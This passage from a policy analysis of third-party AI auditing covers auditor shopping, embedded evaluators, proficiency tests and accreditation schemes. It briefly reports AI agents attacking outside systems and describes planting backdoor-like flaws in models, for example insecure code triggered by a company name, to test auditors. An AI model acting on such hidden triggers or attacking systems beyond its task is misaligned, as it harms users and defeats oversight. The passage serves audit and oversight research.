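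The program's audits cover how a company makes and monitors its devices, but don't determine whether a particular hip implant is safe. The closest equivalent in AI would be an audit of a developer's controls. A similar scale could help auditors in Illinois decide which departures from a safety plan are "material", but it wouldn't require them to test a model in the same way.

The EU only observes the program, but 13 EU notified bodies also work as auditors for it and have issued more than 1,600 EU certificates through combined audits. These firms already audit both with the program's fixed sequence and under the EU's looser rules. Comparing their findings under the two systems could be very informative, if the comparison accounted for differences in what each system requires. The Commission's proposal would promote closer cooperation with the program.

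### When the regulator repeats the review

The FDA deals with inconsistent outside reviewers differently, by keeping the final decision for itself. Since the 1990s, it has accredited private organizations to review applications for many low- and moderate-risk devices. The reviewer examines the manufacturer's evidence and recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide.

In practice, FDA staff often repeated much of the review, so manufacturers that had paid an outside reviewer to save time still had to wait for the agency. In an agreement with the industry that took effect in late 2017, the FDA agreed to plan how to end routine re-review. Its 2020 guidance gave more detail on what it expected from outside reviewers' work and how it would accredit and check them.

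An official who has to sign the decision may want to check even a good review, especially if it leaves out some of the reasoning, so the agency's rechecking doesn't show that the outside reviewers kept getting the answer wrong. But accrediting a reviewer was evidently not enough to make the agency's staff comfortable relying on the result. Designation under California's SB 813 might run into the same difficulty, though California has no staff who would repeat the audit.

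Re-review is useful because the agency learns whether two experts agree about the same file. It doesn't need to re-review every file. If an outside reviewer makes serious mistakes in 30% of its reviews, and the agency can recognize them, checking ten reviews at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one serious mistake.

### Notified bodies for AI

The EU's AI Act extends the notified body system to some AI. The act has two main groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for certain uses, such as hiring and border control, where most developers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the developer needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonized standards. The act doesn't use notified bodies for general-purpose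 models, including the frontier models that Auditors A and B examine.

The AI Act's own notified body procedure, where it applies, gives auditors stronger powers than California or Illinois does. If a notified body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters if other reasonable ways of checking have failed. But the act doesn't specify which tests are adequate or when an auditor should be dissatisfied, so one notified body could accept the developer's results after reading the documentation while another could test the system from scratch.

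The EU has not settled how far these rules will apply to medical devices. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reported that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to keep devices under the act's high-risk requirements. The industry group had wanted separate rules for its sector and said it would now argue for them in the device reform. The Commission's proposal for that reform would move medical devices to the part of the act where most of its requirements don't apply directly. By June, several governments supported a single set of rules for devices that contain AI.

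Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the detail that the AI Act leaves out. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to write them by April 2025, but the organizations missed the deadline. The first draft, on developers' quality management, went out for public comment only in late 2025. Legislators have since postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI, partly because the standards weren't ready. The duties will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Without the standards, each notified body would have to decide for itself what the act means by an "appropriate level of accuracy".

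## How much depends on who picks and pays the auditor?

Medical device makers in Europe choose their own notified bodies, and the largest AI developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors. If those auditors also choose their own methods, a company that knows how the methods differ can hire the auditor whose method is likely to favor it. This auditor shopping can make results too favorable even if every auditor is honest.

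### Five honest auditors

Suppose a state wants AI models to give harmful answers to no more than 2% of dangerous prompts, but its law requires only that the rate be "acceptably low". Five auditors all measure the rate perfectly, and each applies the pass mark it thinks is right. The models' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 4%, so half the models are unsafe by the state's standard.

| Auditor's pass mark | Share of unsafe models it passes | Share of safe models it fails |
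|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0% | 50% |
| **1.5%** | 0% | 25% |
| **2%** | 0% | 0% |
| **2.5%** | 25% | 0% |
| **3%** | 50% | 0% |
| **Average** | 15% | 15% |

If the state assigned auditors at random, 15% of unsafe models would pass and 15% of safe ones would fail. These errors would be random and favor nobody in particular. If every developer hired the most lenient auditor instead, half of the unsafe models would pass and no safe model would fail. The errors would then be biased toward passing models, even though no auditor had changed its standards. The results would also look more consistent, because every developer would face the same pass mark.

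This would happen even if each developer compared only two auditors, picked at random, and hired the more lenient one. The average pass mark would rise from 2% to 2.5%, and about 28% of unsafe models would pass. Developers could also look for lenient auditors in the operating procedures that California will publish.

The tilt could grow over time, since strict auditors who lose clients have to relax their standards or find other work. Companies can also seek a narrow audit. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a limited scope and issues a favorable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement. A developer could get a reassuring report from even the 1% auditor by asking it to examine only the safest product.

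The state laws' independence clauses restrict financial interests and pay tied to results, but they don't stop a developer from paying a strict auditor in full this year and hiring someone else next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed specified technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

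The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites accounts of audit reports costing as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

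Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
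- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't know to expect them. The results for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys show how unreliable the ordinary audits were:

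| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the legal limit** | 7% | 59% |
| **Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit)** | 73% | 19% |
| **Further below it** | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have invented many readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all the pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. So about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

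The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. It also narrowed the average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' by about 70%. Some auditors apparently still altered their results, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. Selecting auditors for expertise, as California's SB 813 will do, would not have caught this problem, because the same firms behaved differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them.

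Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above them. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

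### A fixed measurement didn't keep auditors honest

Gujarat's auditors had much less discretion than Auditors A and B. The regulations specified the pollutants, the limits and the format of the report, and auditors and colleges used the same technology and standardized procedures. A legislature that mandated a testing method for AI could still get false results if developers kept choosing and paying their auditors.

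Comparing the auditors with each other would not have revealed the problem either. Two auditors who invented particulate readings and each passed 93% of plants at random would still have agreed about 87% of the time. The regulator learned of the problem only because someone with no stake in the result measured the pollution again.

Much of the trouble in Gujarat was auditors fabricating results, so the experiment is better evidence about dishonest auditors than about honest ones who use different methods. Random assignment would stop shopping for auditors in both cases, but it wouldn't make honest auditors agree. In the example of the five auditors, it turns the bias back into noise, so a developer's result depends on which auditor it happens to be assigned.

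The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately and introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the tests, and if nobody checked the results, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee by bribing the auditor.

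The evidence that the bonuses had a separate effect is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers didn't randomize the timing, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI auditing. A college can take a second reading from the same chimney and treat it as the truth. A second laboratory could also remeasure how often a given version of a model gives harmful answers. But if the question is whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the second laboratory may be wrong too, and the bonus would then reward auditors for sharing its mistakes.

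### Car inspections and factory audits

Having more auditors could make it easier for AI developers to shop for a lenient one. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations. Drivers choose their station and want to pass. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper suggests that leniency is especially tempting where the law restricts prices, because stations can't attract drivers by charging less.

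As in Gujarat, a prescribed test didn't prevent the problem. The study didn't assign competitors at random, so areas with many stations may differ in other ways, but the loss of customers is what we would expect if drivers were shopping around for lenient stations. Training and registering many more AI auditors might therefore relieve a shortage but make audits more lenient, unless someone other than the developer assigns the auditors.

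Audit results depend on who conducts the audit as well as who pays for it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, which fits the evidence from Gujarat. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when a member had audited the factory before.

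These are correlations, and a longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. A factory might also have fixed some problems since the auditor's last visit. Still, the results suggest that an audit firm can't guarantee consistency just by giving all its teams the same instructions. A regulator comparing AI auditors would need to know which people did each audit, as well as which firm signed it.

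### A small market with close ties

An inspection station that fails one car loses a tiny part of its business. An AI auditor has far more to lose, because few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois act, and only six signed the White House accord. If an auditor has four clients of equal size, offending one puts a quarter of its income at risk.

*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warned that demand for AI auditors far exceeded supply, and that organizations selling auditor training and certificates might compete by making them cheaper and quicker. Auditors could then look for an easy credential before any company starts looking for a lenient auditor. But scarcity can also protect an auditor's independence, because a developer can't credibly threaten to replace its auditor if the only other qualified firm is fully booked.

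The people in this market often know each other. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. A lead investigator is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluate their models.

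METR has tried to solve the payment problem by taking no money from frontier developers. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can apparently support itself without charging the companies it examines. It does accept free use of their models. In a strongly critical essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that this access is worth millions of dollars and that some of METR's funding traces back to investors in Anthropic. An accounting firm with similar ties might have to decline the job, though neither tie proves that METR has softened a finding.

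An evaluator needs access to a developer's models, records and staff, even if it needs nothing else from the developer. If the developer can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report, the developer has much the same influence as a client who can withdraw a fee. Gyges makes this criticism of METR's position at Anthropic, where Anthropic could revoke any power METR has.

Outsiders can avoid this dependence by testing products that are already public. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Gender Shades, an independent study of facial recognition whose researchers didn't need a company to choose them or give them access. Before that study, the US government's regular tests of such software hadn't measured differences between demographic groups, so they missed that some groups were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. However, outsiders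 can't examine an unreleased model this way, or find out whether a developer followed its safety plan.

Anthropic has proposed a law that would address auditor shopping directly. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from simply picking the most lenient one. The proposal resembles the Gujarat reforms, but its effect would depend largely on how the system rated evaluators. If it rewarded them for agreeing with their peers, Auditor B could get a lower rating than Auditor A for finding something that everyone else had missed.

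### Should evaluators work inside the company?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed.

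Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not reveal what was removed.

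Critics expect embedded evaluators to lose their detachment. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go for drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticize people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory audits give this worry some support, since auditors who had been to a factory before reported fewer violations, and an embedded evaluator goes back to the same company every day.

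The comparison with banks also has limits. Gyges points out that bank supervisors work for the government, which gives them legal powers over the bank. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and can ask it to leave. Gyges also doubts that an organization with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands.

The argument for embedding auditors is that an outsider may not know what to ask for. Chiodo, despite his criticism, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. An evaluator working near the engineers might hear that a safety test kept crashing before a release, while a visitor would see only the final score. A company can also prepare for short visits, as PIP did before its inspections.

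Auditors can do some of this without being based at the company. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But a company that is hiding something can choose which documents to hand over and prepare its staff for interviews. It would be harder for the company to deceive auditors who used its internal systems for months.

An evaluator with access to a company's private account has already found that it differed from the public one. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR saw a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could have learned the private estimate from the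 document alone, so the case supports deep access more clearly than it supports giving evaluators an office.

METR's own assessment followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei had promised not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but outsiders can't check whether he kept that promise.

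Amodei has since gone further, including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could stop a developer from sending its evaluators away, and if it also had someone other than the developer choose them, they would be much more like bank supervisors. But the evaluators would still have to choose a method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because nobody has settled how to measure that risk.

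METR's estimate shows how much that choice can matter even for a simpler question. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5, an evaluator who preferred the first analysis would report that the company had broken its promise, while one who preferred the second would report that it had kept it. METR disclosed both figures, but a developer free to choose between two such evaluators would have an obvious reason to pick the one who preferred the second analysis.

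## Which checks bring auditors closer without prescribing one method?

Because the same team had tried several analyses, METR could tell readers that the answer depended on which one it used. If two evaluators had each run only one, they might not have known that they disagreed. Other professions have ways to detect and narrow such differences without prescribing a method, and AI evaluators are starting to copy some of them.

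### Proficiency tests

Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water take regular proficiency tests. An organizer prepares one large batch of water, sends every laboratory a sample and asks how much lead it contains. Each laboratory normally uses its everyday method. The organizer then converts each answer into a z-score:

z = (result − reference value) / standard deviation

The reference value is the organizer's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation is the spread the organizer considers normal for this kind of measurement. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score outside that range is a warning, and if the score reaches 3 or −3, the laboratory has to look for the cause.

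Suppose an organizer gives AI auditors copies of the same model and asks how often it answers dangerous requests harmfully. The reference value is 12%, and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. An auditor who reports 21% gets a z-score of (21 − 12) / 3 = 3. If results followed a normal distribution, only about 3 in 1,000 would be at least this far from the reference value in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor may have graded too harshly, or counted a request as a failure if any of several attempts succeeded.

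The organizer has to allow for small samples. An auditor who drew 50 requests at random and graded every answer correctly would still have about a 12% chance of a z-score beyond 2. With 500 requests, the chance would be close to zero.

AI auditors are easier to compare than chemists in one respect, because copies of a model are identical and don't degrade in transit. But the reference value is harder to establish. A chemist can create one by dissolving a known amount of lead in pure water. An organizer could estimate a model's failure rate by paying experts to grade many thousands of answers, but only after deciding which requests to include and what counts as a failure. More testing may always raise the estimate of how much a model could help a skilled hacker, because someone may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

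Organizers who have no independent reference value often use the participants' median. Suppose nine auditors work as Auditor A did and report that a model completes between 10% and 14% of a set of dangerous tasks. A tenth works as Auditor B did and gets 40%. If the median is 12% and the standard deviation is again 3 points, the tenth auditor's z-score is above 9. An organizer who treated this as a failed test would disqualify the only auditor who found the capability. Someone therefore has to investigate a high z-score before deciding who made the mistake.

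The AI safety institutes' joint test of Llama 3.1 worked much like a small proficiency test. By comparing their work, the institutes nearly eliminated the difference in their math scores, but not the difference in their reading scores, which arose because they had deliberately used different prompts. A proficiency test can reveal a difference in procedure, but auditors may have good reasons to keep it.

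Most such exercises compare numbers. An organizer could also ask each auditor whether the model met the developer's threshold and whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its plan. The organizer could then see how much the auditors disagree about pass marks and overall opinions.

Auditors may also work more carefully when they know that someone will compare their results, so organizers of such comparisons in other fields sometimes disguise the test sample as an ordinary customer's. That would be difficult in AI because an auditor with only a few clients would be suspicious of a new one that nobody had heard of.

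### Models with planted flaws

When there is no reference value, an organizer can create one by training a known flaw into a model. For example, the organizer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a user mentions a particular company, then ask auditors to find the flaw. Because the organizer knows the right answer, this exercise can reveal errors that every auditor shares as well as differences among them. The exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective worked this way.

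The exercise should include some unaltered models. Suppose auditors examine 20 models, ten of which have a planted flaw. One auditor flags nine of the flawed models and one of the sound ones. Another flags all ten flawed models but also seven sound ones. A developer would have little reason to believe a warning from the second auditor, even though that auditor missed none of the flawed models.

Ten flawed models are too few to rank auditors precisely. An auditor who catches 80% of such flaws on average has about a 12% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten, and one who catches only 60% has about a 17% chance of catching eight or more. A regulator would need either many more models or a very low passing score to remove weak auditors from a register.

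The main limit is that planted flaws may be unlike natural ones. An organizer can only plant a flaw that somebody has thought of, and usually does so with a short burst of extra training, which may produce a sharp, isolated quirk. A natural flaw can develop over months of training and appear weakly across many situations, and the developer may not have a name for it. Auditors could also become good at spotting traces of the extra training, for instance by comparing the altered model with the public version, a skill that would be useless in a real audit.

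Organizers could partly solve this by using old models whose natural flaws came to light after release, though auditors may have read about those flaws. A mixture of planted and natural flaws is probably the best available test. If auditors who did well on the planted flaws did no better than other auditors on the natural ones, the organizers would know not to rely on planted flaws.

### Peer review among food inspectors

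In *Does Peer Review Work?*, legal scholar Daniel Ho (2017) measured how much food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, disagreed, then tested whether peer review reduced the disagreement. Inspectors in many fields vary widely. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear safety inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

Beginning in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, filled in separate forms and discussed their differences. In weekly meetings, the group worked through the rules that caused the most confusion, and the county used the results to write guidance and plan training. The other half worked as usual.

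In about 60% of the joint visits, two inspectors in the same kitchen cited major violations differently. Because an inspection covers many items, that figure can result from infrequent disagreement on each one. If a form had 25 major items and a single difference was enough to count, the inspectors would need to disagree on only about 3.6% of items to reach 60%.

Accounts of the trial differ on how serious the disagreements were. According to *Two heads are better than one* (2016), a post on the health department's blog, Public Health Insider, inspectors generally agreed about the risks, and the 60% came from how they documented violations. In an article that same month, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, reported that inspectors also disagreed about how large a risk was. The department had an interest in reassuring diners, but both accounts may be right about different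 visits.

The inspectors disagreed although they had the same evidence and the same rules. The federal model food code is nearly 800 pages long, so even a long rulebook evidently leaves room for disagreement about whether a particular bowl of salad dressing violates it.

Ho measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups had carried out independently. Using independent inspections matters because people may behave differently with a colleague watching. Inspectors in the peer review group detected 17% to 19% more violations, and the strictness of individual inspectors appeared to vary less. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

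Peer review can raise the average number of violations cited while narrowing the gap between inspectors. Suppose a lenient inspector cites two violations per visit and a strict one cites four. After peer review, the lenient inspector cites three and the strict one still cites four. The average has risen 17%, from 3 to 3.5, and the gap has halved. This would be the most valuable kind of convergence for AI audits, because a developer shopping for a lenient auditor depends on that gap.

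Peer review also spread better procedures without anyone mandating them. Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years of experience, routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Three of Solis's colleagues mentioned learning from him. An AI auditor who usually tests only the released model could learn in the same way by watching Auditor B.

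The trial is limited evidence about agreement. Inspectors in the peer review group got joint visits, weekly discussions and targeted training together, so the trial can't show which of these mattered most. More citations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections, since nobody had a correct list of each kitchen's violations to check them against. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019), a later account of the trial, reports that substantial differences among inspectors remained. Optional peer review had no consistent effect on the economists who estimated the effects of DACA, so the intensity of the King County program may have mattered.

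When King County later began posting ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent inspectors, who recorded risks without reporting them to the restaurants, found no matching improvement in the kitchens. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made the county inspectors more lenient. Those inspectors were public employees whom the restaurants did not choose or pay. AI auditors, whose findings could lead to a $1 million fine for a client, will probably feel more pressure.

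The trial's joint visits took fairly little of the inspectors' time. Two inspectors working together do half as many inspections in a day as they would separately, so one joint day in a five-day week uses about a tenth of their capacity, plus the time for meetings. After the trial, the county extended peer review to all its food inspectors but held it only monthly or every two months.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and few developers would welcome a second team to repeat an audit that long. Two auditors could instead separately examine one important question, such as whether a safeguard works, and then compare their work. They would usually be commercial rivals, though, and each might hesitate to show the other its methods.

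In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, calls on every frontier AI company to give several evaluation organizations inside access. The Forum also wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees. If companies agreed, the public would get some of its first direct evidence of how often evaluators of the same developer disagree. However, the letter calls for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", and if one organization covers biology and another covers hacking, they will have no conclusions about the same risk to compare.

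### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation assesses the organization that employs the auditors, whereas peer review compares auditors' judgments on a case. In AI, accreditation is most established for bodies that certify management systems. A company can hire one of these bodies to check whether it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organizations should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for the certification bodies.

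ISO/IEC 42006 builds on an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. Under the two standards together, a certification body must:

- remain impartial, which rules out certifying a system that it helped to design
- use auditors who understand AI, its risks and the management standard
- work out how much time each audit needs and be able to justify the figure
- leave the final decision to someone who did not carry out the audit
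- return at least once a year and renew the certificate every three years

An accreditation body then checks whether the certification body meets these requirements, and usually watches some of its audits. Several US firms have gone through this process. Schellman, which Desai runs, says it was the first firm that the US accreditation board ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Aprio, an accounting and advisory firm, followed in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

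These requirements should make some audits more alike. Certification bodies all judge companies against the same management standard, and the rule on audit time makes it harder for one to win business by offering a two-day audit where others would need two weeks. But they audit a company's management, which is different from testing a model. If a developer's written process requires a biological weapons test before each release, the certification auditor checks that the process exists, that qualified people ran the test and that somebody acted on the results. The developer could pass even if the test was Auditor A's four hundred written questions, because the certification auditor doesn't have to check whether a better test would have found a dangerous capability.

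ISO/IEC 17025 is the usual standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and compare those results with other laboratories' where possible, for example through proficiency tests. An accreditor could apply similar rules to AI testers and still let them choose their methods. It would first need assessors who could tell whether a method for measuring, say, a model's hacking ability was good enough.

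A common standard for AI testing may not settle that question. The US standards agency NIST has outlined a draft that it hopes international standards bodies will develop. The draft would offer a framework for designing tests but would not recommend particular methods in detail, because testing methods are changing quickly. Two laboratories could follow it and still get the results that Auditors A and B did.

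Others have proposed accreditation more specific to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues want a program with several tiers and endorsements for specialties, along with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to both accredit and fund evaluators. An endorsement in biology would be more informative than a general certificate, especially if the auditor had to earn it by examining altered models.

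Experience with medical devices suggests that approving auditors is not enough to make them consistent. European notified bodies kept demanding different amounts of evidence after the EU tightened the process for approving them. Accreditation can exclude firms that lack the people or procedures to do the work, but the remaining firms may still disagree because they are competent in different ways.

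### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a way to label audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend largely on what the auditor could see and how much it had to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
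| **AAL-2** | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose one auditor gives a developer a clean report at AAL-1 and another reports a serious problem at AAL-2. The labels show that the second auditor had better access and may have found something the first couldn't. Without them, a reader might think that one of the auditors was incompetent. The levels therefore help most with disagreements that come from differences in scope and access.

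AAL labels do much less to make audits consistent when two auditors work at the same level. Auditors would still choose their own tests, so two AAL-2 auditors could have identical access and run very different experiments. They could also disagree about which level they had reached. Companies have an interest in getting a higher label, so auditors might compete by awarding labels generously unless an outside body checks them.

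Higher levels will also cost more, since the auditor needs more staff time and the developer must find secure ways to share its secrets. Reaching AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require new research, which Brundage and colleagues suggest philanthropists, governments and AI companies should fund. If a law required the highest level today, no auditor could provide it.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist

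In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, the lab behind the study of how models treat famous users, founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 covers the conditions evaluators work under, such as their independence from the developer, but lets them choose their tests. Evaluators answer the same questions in each report, so readers can compare one report with another.

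METR has used the checklist in several reports. In the essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that some of the checklist's questions are too narrow. One question is whether any of the staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for this, but a reader who compared only the checklist answers would miss it.

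Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, but it does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the interpretability company Goodfire would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Bak-Coleman notes that this investment would not disqualify Goodfire under AEF-1.

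Most of these criticisms concern independence, but the question about employment also shows how a shared form can produce inconsistent answers. One evaluator might answer it literally, while another might mention a pending job offer because a reader would want to know. A longer form that defines the period covered would probably make answers more consistent with little extra work.

Disclosure does more to bring auditors into agreement when someone uses it to repeat an evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to publish enough for others to judge the limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, replicate it.

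### AIUC-1 and the accountants

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is working on a certification that comes closer to a common test. In October 2026, it announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. The partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). It is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the institute's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

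The offering seems to combine two existing products, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant examines a service company's controls over customer data. AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents, and it covers data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Schellman says more than 60 corporate security leaders helped develop it. In *AIUC-1*, a podcast about the standard, people from AIUC and Schellman discuss quarterly updates, thousands of simulated attacks and a report of about 100 pages.

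Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 involves testing the product. When AIUC certified an AI agent that KPMG had built for internal use, the agent went through more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). Some checked whether it made things up, and others used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Shared tests should reduce disagreement about procedure. Companies accept them by contract, so no law has to prescribe them.

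The number of tests does not show that assessors agree. Several firms can now assess companies against AIUC-1, including Schellman and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), which announced its accreditation in November. AIUC could measure their consistency by having two of them assess the same agent without seeing each other's work. If AIUC supplied identical tests and graded the results itself, the two firms' scores would almost certainly match, but both assessments would share any weakness in AIUC's tests.

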